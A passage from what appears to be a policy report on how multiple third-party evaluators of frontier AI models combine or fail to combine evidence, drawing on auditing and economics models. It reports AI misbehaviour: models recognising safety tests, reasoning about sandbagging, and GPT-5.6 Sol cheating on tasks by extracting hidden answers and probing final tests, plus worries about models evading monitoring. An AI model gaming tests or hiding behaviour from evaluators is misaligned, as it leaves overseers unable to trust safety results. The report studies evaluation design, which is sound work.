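or about 22% of hazards. The evaluators are individually as good as before, but together they miss more than three times as many. Adding a fifth with the same access lowers the figure only to 21%, and no number of them can lower it below 20%.

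If one of the four evaluators were given access to the closed area and found 62.5% of the hazards there too, the share of missed hazards would fall to about 9%. A single dedicated evaluator with full access would match the original four if it found 78% of all hazards. So if limited access is the main reason evaluators miss the same hazards, a developer can do more for readers by widening one evaluator's access than by adding another evaluator with the same limits.

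Readers who don't know about the closed area will be too reassured. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% estimate that the model has the hazard, and evaluators never raise false alarms. Four all-clears should reduce the estimate to 0.7% if failures are unrelated, but only to 2.3% if the evaluators share the access limit.

### What AI evaluators have in common

Evaluators who test the same checkpoint will all miss behaviour that appears only in an earlier one, as in Apollo's example of the Hugging Face attack. If they all test the model at launch, they can also all miss the effects of later changes. UK AISI recommends testing again when a developer adds tools such as web search, fine-tunes a model or lets it handle longer inputs, because each change can add capabilities.

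Limited access to a company's records also affects every evaluator working under the same terms. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol before release and worried that further training might teach future models to evade OpenAI's monitoring. METR wrote that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot rule this out, which requires deep access to internal systems. Ten evaluators who could only send questions to the model would have the same problem.

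Public benchmarks can mislead every evaluator who uses them. If the questions or answers were in a model's training data, or the model can find them online during the test, it will look more capable than it is. Faulty questions may make it look less capable. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists both problems as standard risks and advises evaluators to use private or new tasks where possible. Private tasks also make two evaluators less likely to ask the same bad question.

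Shared software is harder to avoid. To test a model on long tasks, an evaluator needs a "harness", the software through which the model uses tools, keeps track of its work and recovers from mistakes. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models through Codex, its coding tool, and advises them on getting the best performance. METR received a Codex setup guide for its evaluation of Sol. Evaluators also share tools that don't come from developers. UK AISI wrote the open-source testing framework Inspect, and METR moved its tests to it, so a fault in Inspect could affect both.

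OpenAI has a good reason for its request, since a poor harness can make a model seem less capable than it is. Too little computation can have the same effect. When UK AISI raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) in a simulated cyberattack, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. Several evaluators who all stopped at 10 million tokens would have agreed on an estimate that was too low.

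A common tool can be worth having even if it makes evaluators' errors more alike. Suppose OpenAI's guidance halves the variance of each evaluator's error but raises the correlation between errors from 0.2 to 0.6. The variance of four evaluators' average falls from 0.40*σ*² to 0.35*σ*², so readers get a slightly more reliable estimate. They would gain more if each evaluator ran the common baseline and then tried its own harness, which OpenAI's request allows.

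Evaluators also use AI models to grade other models' answers, because people can't read them all. OpenAI (2025) tested whether users could trick Anthropic's Claude models and its own into giving harmful help. Claude models at first appeared slightly less resistant than OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI's researchers concluded that the automatic grader's errors caused most of the gap. In one case, Claude Opus 4 answered a landlord who wanted to disguise discrimination against tenants by giving lawful criteria to apply equally to everyone, and the grader marked the reply as a failure. A second evaluator using the same grader would probably have found the same gap. UK AISI reduces this risk by calibrating its automatic graders against scores from human experts.

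The shared error that is hardest to remove comes from the model itself. If a model recognises tests and behaves well in them, every evaluator who relies on recognisable tests will get the same reassuring result. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when it understood that a high score could lead OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. According to OpenAI, the model still answered almost every question correctly, but its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of the samples, compared with 0% of samples without that threat.

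METR also saw Sol reasoning about the test environment. It was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved fairly openly, since OpenAI had detected and reported the misbehaviour. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because such a model might have learned to avoid detection. Clean reports from several evaluators would not rule that out. Records of the model's behaviour in ordinary use, when it had less reason to suspect a test, would be more informative.

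### When two teams tested the same models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its safety tests on its own models and the other's public models. They exchanged the results privately, then published them in August. The models are now old, but the exercise is still useful evidence about what a second team adds.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's teams used different tests and agreed on some broad patterns. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with harmful requests more readily than o3 did. OpenAI's tests also found those two models easier to trick than its reasoning models. Because the companies built their tests separately, a shared fault in the tests is a less likely explanation for this agreement than if both had used the same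 ones. Anthropic's team also reported that o3 and o4-mini were overall at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models, which it had no commercial reason to do.

The exercise also exposed errors that arose because a team was unfamiliar with the other company's models. Anthropic ran its main tests in a harness built for Claude, so OpenAI's models had to use tools in an unfamiliar way. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool errors in about 6% of all transcripts, most often by saying they would use a tool and then stopping. Anthropic also couldn't run tests that required the models' private reasoning. Neither company claimed to have made a precise comparison.

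Even within Anthropic's team, the method affected the result. In the main set of tests, an AI "auditor" held long conversations with each model in invented situations, and o3 often did as well as Claude or better. A second auditor, which chose how to probe each model and tried many short conversations, found no such advantage for o3. Claude models conducted and scored both sets of tests, so a blind spot they share could have affected both.

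OpenAI said that Anthropic's tests had confirmed some of its internal findings and covered subjects outside its usual priorities, such as whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour in long conversations. It also called for more standard testing software, which would make such testing easier and might have prevented the tool errors. Bowman and colleagues expected close coordination between developers to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because it takes so much work. They preferred to release tests for anyone to use. That would bring in more testers, but any flaw in the released tests would affect all of their results.

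Anthropic (2026) ran simulated tests of harmful behaviour by AI agents on models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Like METR's study of four companies, these tests allow comparisons between developers but don't give a second team's opinion of any of them.

Before February 2025, UK AISI signed a memorandum of understanding with its American counterpart and began joint tests. If the institutes agree on the tasks, harness and scoring beforehand and publish one conclusion, the result is close to one report from a larger team. Sharing secret material is a better reason to work jointly, because UK AISI can use national security information that a nonprofit evaluator would not normally have, and two governments could compare such information.

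### One team's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of the model Sol shows how much results can vary even when the team, model and data stay the same. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, and METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its trial submissions to learn what the final tests would check.

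METR had to decide how to score these attempts:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The interval around the first estimate doesn't include the second because it reflects uncertainty about how Sol would do on other tasks, but not about which scoring rule to use.

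There is a case for each of the three rules. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, so it makes sense to count those attempts as failures. But it might have succeeded honestly if cheating had been impossible, which is a reason to leave them out. Counting them as successes overstates skill at the intended task, though someone worried about what Sol could achieve by any means might still want that figure.

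METR was also running out of difficult tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks were meant to take a person 16 hours or more. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The scoring of cheating had mattered less for an earlier model, GPT-5.4, whose estimate fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR stopped counting cheating as success.

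METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Another evaluator that used those scores would have based its conclusion partly on the same evidence.

One evaluator published all three numbers and explained why they differed, which served readers better than three evaluators publishing one number each would have. If the three had each chosen a different rule, they would have seemed to disagree about Sol when they disagreed only about how to treat cheating. If all three had followed METR's usual rule, they would have agreed on 11.3 hours, and readers might have taken the agreement for confirmation.

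### Twenty-nine teams and one data set

Such choices also matter outside AI. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Every team had the same data on 146,028 player-referee pairs.

The teams expressed their results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 1.31 means the odds of a red card are 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest-skinned. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant increase and nine did not. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position or league. They had commented on one another's methods and had a chance to revise their own before submitting these results.

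The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and other analysts' ratings of the quality of each analysis explained little of the spread, so a reader could not have found the right answer by picking the best-qualified team. A reader who saw only one report would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of reading that there was no significant relationship. The median of the 29 reports is a much safer guide, and their range shows how much the answer depends on method.

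But no team could correct a gap in the data. The organisers needed photographs to rate players' skin tone, and had them for only 1,586 of the 2,053 players. The players without photographs tended to be new or to have just moved up from a lower league. If referees treated those players differently, all 29 teams would have missed it. The data also couldn't show why players received red cards, however many teams studied it.

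No AI developer is likely to give twenty-nine teams access. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data* relays the researchers' advice that, when so many teams cannot be recruited, a single team can run every defensible analysis of the data and report the whole range of results. METR did a small version of this for Sol. A dedicated evaluator could do it routinely, which would give readers some of the benefit of several teams, but it would still decide for itself which analyses were defensible. In *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, adding experts generally improved accuracy much more than having one expert use more methods, so a second team would probably think of choices the first had overlooked.

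### What readers can learn from disagreement

The differences between reports reflect only the errors that the evaluators do not share. Suppose a reader treats four reports as independent and uses the differences between them to estimate the variance of their average. If the reports' errors have a correlation of 0.5, that estimate will be too low by a factor of five. A higher correlation makes the reports agree more closely and the underestimate larger. Agreement should therefore reassure readers only if the evaluators could have reached different findings.

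Evaluators can help readers see how much their evidence overlaps by listing the material they used. *Combining Overlapping Information* studies how a decision-maker should combine the opinions of experts who share information. In the simplest case, the reader only has to count. If two evaluators each read ten transcripts and find no deception, but five of those transcripts are the same, the reader has evidence from 15 transcripts instead of 20. METR and Apollo could publish which of OpenAI's models and training runs they studied without revealing what was in them.

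Disagreement is useful when readers can trace it to a cause. If an evaluator with access to internal records reports a problem that outside testers missed, the difference suggests that the records matter and that readers should discount the outside testers' all-clear. If two evaluators disagree because they treat cheating differently, readers can choose the rule that fits their decision. If neither evaluator explains its method, readers may just average the two results, but the average of 11 and 270 hours is not a meaningful figure for Sol.

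Some disagreements don't need to be resolved because they wouldn't change the decision. If a regulator restricted models with time horizons over eight hours, all three of METR's estimates for Sol would lead to the same decision. With a 40-hour limit, the decision would depend on the scoring rule, so the regulator should choose that rule before seeing any results.

When it is unclear why two evaluators' results differ, they can score each other's transcripts. If they give the same transcripts different scores, their scoring rules or graders differ. If they agree on the scores but one set of transcripts contains far more misbehaviour, the difference comes from the tests, the harness or the access the developer gave them.

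## Does dividing the work among evaluators weaken it?

The calculations so far treated each evaluator's chance of finding a hazard as fixed. In practice, an evaluator may look less hard if somebody else is checking the same claim. Each evaluator also has to learn how the developer's systems work before it can find much. Both effects favour fewer evaluators, though how strongly depends on who gets credit for findings and how much time the evaluators have.

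### When each evaluator counts on the other

Suppose detecting a hazard is worth *V* to an evaluator, and finding it with probability *E* costs *cE*²/2, where a higher *c* means a more expensive search. Because the cost rises with the square of *E*, each further increase in *E* costs more than the last. A lone evaluator keeps searching until a little more *E* costs as much as it is worth, at *E* = *V*/*c*. If *V*/*c* is 0.5, it finds the hazard 50% of the time.

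Now let two equally capable evaluators examine the same claim, and let each care only that somebody finds the hazard. Extra effort by the first matters only when the second misses, which has probability 1 − *E*₂. The first therefore chooses

*E*₁ = 0.5 × (1 − *E*₂),

and the second reasons in the same way. Both end up at one third. Together they find the hazard 1 − (2/3)² = 56% of the time, instead of the 75% they would reach if each worked as hard as it would alone. Four such evaluators each look hard enough to find it 23% of the time, and together they find it 65% of the time instead of 94%. Economists call this free-riding.

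The second evaluator still helps a little here, and the two together spend slightly less than the lone evaluator. The bigger danger is that readers don't notice the drop in effort. Suppose a reader initially puts the chance that the hazard exists at 10%, and the evaluators never raise false alarms. If both report no hazard, a reader who assumes full effort would lower the estimate to 2.7%, but the correct estimate is 4.7%.

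Free-riding can make two evaluators worse than one if they also divide the responsibility. If each suffers only half the damage when both miss a hazard, each finds it 20% of the time, and at least one finds it 36% of the time. Credit for finding a hazard has the opposite effect, as the table shows for the same *V* and *c*.

| What motivates each of the two evaluators | Each finds the hazard | At least one finds it |
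|---|---|---|
| Half the damage if both miss it | 20% | 36% |
| The full value of detection, whoever makes it | 33% | 56% |
| Credit for finding it, with a coin toss if both do | 40% | 64% |
| Full credit for finding it, even if the other does too | 50% | 75% |
| Full credit, and embarrassment if only the other finds it | 67% | 89% |

In the last row, embarrassment is half as bad for an evaluator as a finding is good. Each evaluator then works harder than it would alone, because a miss is more embarrassing when a rival is diligent.

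Readers can only give credit in this way if they know who found what. When two evaluators sign one report, as METR and Redwood Research did after the Hugging Face attack, readers usually credit both. Sealed reports would stop a second evaluator from copying the first one's findings as well as its exaggerations. But evaluators who compete for credit have less reason to share leads, and more reason to present a weak finding as a serious one.

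Nobody has measured how much AI evaluators free-ride. The model probably overstates the harm, because it counts any effort an evaluator withdraws from a claim as lost. An evaluator that trusts a colleague to cover one claim may spend the time on one that nobody was checking.

### The cost of learning a developer's systems

An evaluator new to a company must learn where it keeps its records, what its monitors cover and whom to ask. Suppose this takes four weeks, and that the evaluator then finds a given hazard at a steady rate of 5% a week, so the chance of having found it after *t* weeks of searching is 1 − *e*^(−0.05*t*). The evaluators share 24 evaluator-weeks equally and, for now, all search in the same way.

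| Evaluators | Weeks each | Total weeks spent learning | Total weeks spent searching | Chance of finding the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 4 | 20 | 63% |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 55% |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 8 | 33% |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | 0 | 0% |

Different methods could make up for the lost time if they made the search faster. Four evaluators would match one if combining their methods raised the discovery rate from 5% to 12.5% per week of searching, while two would need to raise it only to 6.25%.

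Different methods might instead reach different hazards. Even then, the four evaluators in the example would find fewer hazards than the lone evaluator. Each searches for two weeks and finds about 10% of the hazards its method can reach. If no two methods reached the same hazard, the four together would find 38% as many hazards as one method can reach, compared with 63% for the lone evaluator. Two evaluators could find up to 66%, so they would find slightly more than the lone evaluator if their methods barely overlapped.

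The answer changes with more time. Apollo's six people at OpenAI have about 104 evaluator-weeks over four months. Suppose that each method can reach 60% of hazards, independently of the other methods.

| Total evaluator-weeks | One evaluator finds | Four evaluators find |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 38% | 21% |
| 104 | 60% | 87% |

After 104 weeks, the lone evaluator has found nearly everything its method can find. The four lose 16 weeks to learning but gain much more from their other methods. One evaluator is therefore better for a short assessment, while a long one can support several.

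The example treats an evaluator as one person. If each of Apollo's six staff needed four weeks to learn OpenAI's systems, they would need 24 weeks in total, whether they worked for one organisation or six. One organisation saves time only to the extent that its staff can teach each other or that it returns for another assessment. An evaluator that returned for a second 24-week assessment of much the same systems could search for the whole period and would have a 70% chance of finding the hazard. That is an advantage of a dedicated evaluator, though long contact with the developer may also make it lenient.

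### Apollo's case for depth

Apollo Research applies a similar argument to AI. It accepts that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could feasibly learn. But understanding how scheming emerges in a model probably takes different skills from building one, and detecting scheming doesn't help a company develop its products or stand out from its competitors. An outside evaluator can therefore bring the relevant experts together and use their research across several developers. Apollo adds that this works only if such assessments become normal, since one cooperative developer would not be enough.

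This is an argument for having few evaluators on each subject, which is different from having one for each developer. An evaluator that studies scheming at five companies has to learn one subject and five sets of internal systems, while one that covers every claim at a single company has to learn one set of systems but also biology, cybersecurity and all the other subjects. OpenAI's autumn agreements follow Apollo's pattern, since each of the four organisations has its own question. None of them can leave its question to the others, so free-riding shouldn't be much of a problem, but each has to learn OpenAI's internal systems.

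Whether evaluators benefit more from experience with one company or with several probably depends on the risk. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon requires expertise that carries over easily from one company's model to another's. Whether a company's monitors cover all its agents depends on that company's software, so experience elsewhere would help less.

Apollo Research (2026) also argues that outside evaluators need deeper access because a deceptive model may recognise tests and behave well in them. That would include "white-box" access, which lets evaluators study a model's inner workings as well as its answers. If Apollo is right, one team with such access would be worth more than many testers without it.

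Secrecy is another reason to keep the number of evaluators small, because each additional organisation that sees sensitive material could leak it. But the fewer evaluators a developer admits, the more readers depend on the honesty of each. Apollo Research's principles for embedded evaluation, published in September 2026, call for public reports on specific claims.

Apollo has a stake in this because it is one of the organisations that would get the access. The argument about test recognition is still convincing, since METR had similar worries about GPT-5.6 Sol. The argument shows that at least one evaluator on each subject should have deep access, but not that a second evaluator with equally deep access would add little.

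### Evaluators who gather evidence in order to persuade

The free-riders above want someone to find the hazard, but an evaluator might instead gather evidence to win readers over to its own view. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) found in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* that rivals with opposite views can make each other work less, though one might expect them to work harder.

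In the model, experts first decide how much effort to put into gathering evidence, then decide what to show. They can hide evidence but can't fake it, and they care only about what the reader believes in the end. A small example with invented figures shows why each expert puts in less effort when there are others.

In a simple example, a system is equally likely to be safe or hazardous. An evaluator that wants readers to think it safe can run a test that is right 80% of the time but produces a usable result in half of all attempts. The evaluator publishes good results and hides bad ones. A reader who sees a good result puts the chance that the system is safe at 80%. A reader who expected a test and sees nothing suspects a bad result and puts the chance at 40%. Publishing a good result thus raises the reader's estimate by 40 percentage points compared with publishing nothing. The evaluator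 gets a good result a quarter of the time, so running the test raises the estimate by 10 points on average.

A second evaluator now always publishes the result of a weaker test, which is right 65% of the time. If the first evaluator's test would have come out well, the system is probably safe, so the second test will probably come out well too. In those cases, the second test raises the reader's estimate from 40% to 43% on average, even if the first evaluator does nothing. If the first evaluator publishes a good result, it still expects the reader's estimate to average 80%. Its good result is therefore now worth about 37 points, and running the test is worth 9.1.

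If running the test is as bad for the evaluator as losing 9.5 points, the test is worth running only when the evaluator works alone. When the evaluator works alongside others, the reader has only the weaker test, and the mean squared error rises from 0.220 to 0.228, leaving the reader worse off than with one biased evaluator.

The first evaluator loses less by staying silent because the second one corrects the reader's excessive suspicion. According to Kartik and colleagues, this happens whether the experts share a bias or have opposite ones, so choosing a critic as the second evaluator doesn't prevent it. But they say the result depends heavily on the assumption that an expert gains as much from moving the reader's belief from 40% to 50% as from 80% to 90%. An evaluator that mainly wants a regulator to allow a release gains a great deal from persuading the regulator past its threshold for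 approval, and nothing from persuasion that falls short. Adding a second evaluator could then affect its effort differently.

In this kind of model, requiring evaluators to publish everything can discourage testing. Xu and Suen (2012) point out in *Investment in Concealable Information* that a sender who has to reveal all its evidence has no reason to collect any, because good results raise the reader's belief, bad results lower it, and the two cancel out on average. An evaluator under such a rule needs another motive to run tests, such as a fee or a wish to know the answer. AI evaluators generally have at least one of these, so this drawback matters less for them than for a lobbyist.

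#### The cost of publishing and the cost of hiding

Evaluators that already have their evidence may also publish less when others are reporting. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, examined how this depends on what it costs to publish or to hide evidence. The results differ sharply:

- If neither costs anything, each sender publishes exactly what it would have published alone, and the reader gains from the extra source.
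- If publishing is costly, each sender publishes less when others are reporting. The reader can end up worse off than with a single sender, even if the senders have opposite biases.
- If hiding evidence is costly, each sender publishes more when others are reporting, and the reader always gains.

When publishing evidence has a downside for the sender, a sender with mildly favourable evidence may keep quiet, and the reader then thinks worse of its case than the sender does. The sender expects other people's reports to correct part of that mistake anyway, so it has less reason to publish. When hiding evidence has a downside, a sender hides it only if silence leaves the reader with a better view of its case than the evidence supports. Other reports would tend to correct that view, so the sender has less reason to hide the evidence.

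Publishing takes an evaluator weeks of negotiation over redactions and risks annoying the developer. An evaluator that hides its findings could be penalized for breaking a duty to report, or embarrassed if a whistleblower reveals what it knew. Under the present agreements, publishing is probably the greater burden. If so, giving one evaluator better access could leave readers worse off, because Kartik and colleagues show that this can happen when publishing is burdensome and a sender becomes more likely to have evidence. At least in this model, a duty to report serious findings would make each additional evaluator a clear benefit rather than a possible drawback.

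### Paying for both sides of the case

An older argument for hiring opponents comes from *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999), which examines how to get investigators to look for evidence on both sides of a question when their pay can depend only on the final decision.

Suppose a regulator limits a system's release by default. It bans the system if it sees only evidence of danger, and allows a full release if it sees only evidence of safety. If it sees both, they cancel and the release stays limited. Searching for either kind of evidence costs the investigator *k* and succeeds 30% of the time.

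The regulator could hire one neutral investigator and pay a bonus whenever the decision moves away from a limited release. An investigator who searches one side earns the bonus 30% of the time. One who searches both sides earns it when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time. The second search adds only 12 percentage points because it sometimes turns up evidence that cancels what the first found. If each search costs *k*, the bonus must be at least *k*/0.12, or 8.3*k*, to make the second search worthwhile. The regulator then pays 3.5*k* on average for work that costs 2*k*.

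The regulator could instead hire two advocates, paying one for a ban and the other for a full release. If both search, each wins 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of the time. A bonus of *k*/0.21, or 4.8*k*, is enough for each, and the regulator pays 2*k* on average. If a search succeeded half the time or more, no bonus of this kind would make the neutral investigator search both sides, but bonuses would still get the two advocates to search one side each.

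A neutral investigator faces a conflict because its second discovery can undermine its first, but an advocate avoids this because it never looks for evidence against its own side. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper that builds on this work, finds that hiring people who already favour one side is even cheaper, because they don't need to be paid as much to search.

The two arguments rest on different assumptions about payment. As Kartik and colleagues note in their 2017 paper, *Investment in concealable information*, Dewatripont and Tirole let the decision-maker promise payments that depend on the outcome, mostly to agents who have no stake of their own. In the 2017 paper's own model, nobody pays the experts for winning. AI evaluation looks more like this second case, because METR takes no fee and OpenAI says its payments never depend on results. A regulator that wanted the benefits of advocacy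 would have to pay both advocates itself and make sure both had access to the evidence.

*Information Gatekeepers*, by Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey, models two adversaries who spend resources on public evidence to influence a decision. The theory predicts that if evidence becomes more expensive for one side, that side collects less and the other collects more. People in a laboratory experiment behaved much as predicted, with mistakes about 15% of the time. This suggests that a developer could skew the evidence in its favor, without barring anyone, by making access slow and expensive for a critic but easy for a friendly evaluator.

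Letting the two sides question each other doesn't reliably fix this either. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi modelled a court in which each party can test the other to suggest that it has withheld something. They found that cross-examination without suitable safeguards made the court's decisions worse.

### Two auditors for one set of accounts

Some countries have required companies to hire two financial auditors at once, which gives a rare chance to see what a second checker adds. In a joint audit, two firms examine the same company separately and sign a single report. This is close to replication, except that the two firms share the credit and the blame.

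Deng, Lu, Simunic and Ye (2014), in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, modelled free-riding in such audits. They assumed that a big firm can gather precise evidence more cheaply than a small one, and that it bears more of the cost if the accounts turn out to be wrong, through lawsuits and lost reputation. They compared three arrangements:

| Auditors | Precision of the evidence, compared with one big firm | Fees, compared with one big firm |
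|---|---|---|
| Two big firms | The same | Lower |
| One big firm and one small firm | Lower | Lower if the firms have similar technology and the big one bears most of the cost of errors |

Two big firms could still cost more than one if coordination between them were expensive. Pairing a big firm with a small one matters most for policy, because the European Commission favoured it in 2010 as a way to help smaller firms compete. The EU's audit reform of April 2014 did not make joint audits mandatory (Velte, 2017). Similarly, if a developer asked an experienced evaluator and a newcomer to sign one report, it might help the newcomer grow, but readers of that report could learn less than if the experienced evaluator had worked alone.

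Denmark required joint audits of all listed companies from 1930 to 2005, according to *Joint Audit*, a publication of the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC). When the requirement ended, most companies switched to one auditor. Deng and colleagues cite a count from 2009 in which only 19 of 182 Danish companies had more than one. The companies evidently didn't think a second auditor was worth the money, but they were the ones being audited, and investors might have preferred to keep the second one.

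Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen (2017), in *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit*, used the change to study listed Danish companies outside finance from 2002 to 2010. Joint audits were associated with higher fees, contrary to what the model predicts for two big firms. They measured audit quality by "abnormal accruals", paper profits or losses that a company's ordinary business doesn't seem to explain and that may mean managers have adjusted the figures. They found no significant link between these and joint audits, and concluded that better quality could not explain the higher fees.

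This is the most direct evidence against a second checker, but it is fairly weak. Companies that kept two auditors after 2005 did so by choice, and may have differed from the rest in other ways. Accruals also measure routine adjustments, whereas a second auditor might earn its fee by catching one large fraud in twenty years. *Joint audits*, by André and Schatt, describes an accounting scandal at the Italian business of the telecoms company BT. The audit had spotted no irregularities, and it took a whistleblower and two teams of forensic accountants to uncover the full story. A study of average accruals across a small stock market could easily miss the value of preventing one such case. Rare failures matter even more for AI, so a finding of no average improvement should count for less.

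France has required joint audits of public companies since 1966, but its experience is hard to interpret. Since every listed company has two auditors, researchers can compare only different pairings within France, such as two big firms against one big and one small. Researchers who compare France with countries that use single audits, as André and Schatt do with Italy and the UK, have to separate the effect of the second auditor from differences in law, enforcement and company size. Deng and colleagues describe the findings of earlier studies on audit quality and fees, including work on France and Denmark, as mixed.

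Evidence from Sweden is more favourable. Mazars' *Joint audit series, Part 3* reports a 2012 study by Zerni and others, which found that voluntary joint audits improved actual and perceived quality. Mazars is an audit firm with a commercial interest in joint audits, and companies that volunteer for a second auditor may already be more careful. Volunteering could still be a useful signal to readers, because a company with something to hide has less reason to pay for a second auditor.

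The rules for sharing the work may explain part of Denmark's disappointing results. *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark*, by the French audit regulator H2A, cites a study by Olivier Marnet of the University of Southampton, who noted that the Danish law had no specific rule on how joint auditors should divide their work. The law itself therefore didn't stop one firm from doing most of the audit while the other did little more than sign. Two AI evaluators assigned to the same claim could avoid this by agreeing in advance which tests each would run on its own and publishing who ran each one.

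## What happens when the developer chooses among evaluators?

A developer that commissions separate reports may be able to publish the favourable ones and withhold the rest. A company with joint auditors can't do this, because they sign a single report. The developer can also invite evaluators it expects to be lenient, or stop inviting strict ones. Selecting evaluators or reports to get favourable findings is called evaluator shopping, and it can mislead readers even when every evaluator is honest.

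### The best of four honest reports

Suppose a model's true safety score is 60 out of 100 (the figures are invented). Four unbiased evaluators measure it, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the four results from lowest to highest will be about 50, 57, 63 and 70. If the developer publishes all four, the reader can average them, which cuts the typical error from 10 points to 5. If the developer publishes only the highest, the reader sees a score of about 70, which is one standard deviation too high.

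| Evaluators commissioned | Typical error if the developer publishes every report | Average overstatement if it publishes only the highest | Typical error if the reader believes the highest | Typical error if the reader knows the number and corrects for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 5.6 | 10 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 5 | 10.3 | 12.5 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 15.4 | 16.5 | 5.9 |

A reader who knows that the developer commissioned four reports can subtract 10.3 points from the published figure. The typical error is then 7 points, smaller than an ordinary single report's, because the reader also knows that the other three evaluators reported lower figures. Selective publication still leaves this reader with a less accurate estimate than the average of all four reports would give.

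A reader who doesn't know how many reports the developer commissioned can't correct for its choice among them. A published score of 70 might be the only report on a system that deserves 70, the best of four on a system that deserves 60, or the best of ten on a system that deserves 55, and the published report could look the same in each case. If the reader thinks one report and four reports are equally likely, a natural compromise is to subtract about 5 points. A developer that published the best of four then still looks 5 points too safe, and one that commissioned a single report looks 5 points too dangerous.

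The second developer would like to prove that it didn't shop for a favorable result, but it is much harder to prove that no other evaluations took place than to prove that one did. A public record of each commission, made before any results arrive, would show readers how many evaluations the developer commissioned.

The same thing happens with pass-or-fail results. The first table in this report included a neutral evaluator that misses 20% of hazards and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless systems. If four such evaluators independently test a model that can evade its developer's monitoring, the chance that at least one clears it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. A reader who initially puts the chance that a model has this hazard at 10% should lower that estimate to 2% after an all-clear from the developer's only evaluator, but only to 6% if the developer picked the all-clear from four reports. An all-clear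 from the evaluator that leaned towards the developer also left the reader at 6%, so shopping among neutral evaluators can do as much harm as hiring one biased evaluator. If the developer had to publish every result and all four evaluators cleared the model, the estimate would fall to 0.02%.

### Two theories of competing certifiers

Two well-known economic models of competition between certifiers give opposing results. In Lizzeri (1999), *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, a certifier learns what sellers privately know about their products and chooses how much of it to reveal to buyers. A monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade. Competition can lead to full revelation.

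A certifier can charge a high fee while telling buyers very little. Suppose that products are worth anything from 0 to 100, with all values equally likely, and that only the seller knows the value. The certifier puts the same stamp on every product. Buyers assume that an unstamped product is worthless and pay 50, the average value, for a stamped one. The certifier can therefore charge sellers 50 for the stamp, which leaves them no profit, even though buyers learn nothing from it. If a rival then offers to publish a product's exact value for 10, every seller whose product is worth more than 10 gains by switching. As competition pushes the rival's fee down, more sellers gain by revealing their product's value.

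According to *Opacity and honest certification* (2013), producers have no reason to bribe a certifier that reveals nothing. But they also have no reason to invest in quality, since buyers would never find out.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, model agencies that rate how likely an investment is to default. The "issuer", who wants to sell the investment, pays for the rating:

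1. Each agency posts a fee, studies the investment and gets a signal about whether it is good or bad. The signal is right more often than not.
2. The agency shows the issuer its proposed rating.
3. The issuer pays only if it wants that rating published, so it never pays for a bad one.
4. Investors decide how much to buy. Sophisticated investors understand all this. Trusting investors take published ratings at face value, and if they see no rating, they keep their original opinion.

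An agency can also lie, but it loses its future business if it calls an investment good despite its own signal to the contrary and the investment then defaults. Bolton and colleagues found that one honest agency serves the market better than two honest ones if enough investors are trusting.

An example, again with invented figures, shows how honest information can do harm. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and each agency's signal is right 80% of the time. Two agencies disagree on 32% of investments. When they do, their signals cancel out, and the chance that the investment is good is still 50%. But the issuer publishes only the good rating, and a trusting investor puts the chance at 80%. The table gives the mean squared error of the investor's estimate, which would be 0.25 without any ratings.

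| | One agency, issuer may suppress its rating | Two agencies, issuer may suppress either | Two agencies, both ratings appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting investor | 0.205 | 0.213 | 0.118 |
| Investor who knows how many agencies there are and works out what is missing | 0.160 | 0.118 | 0.118 |

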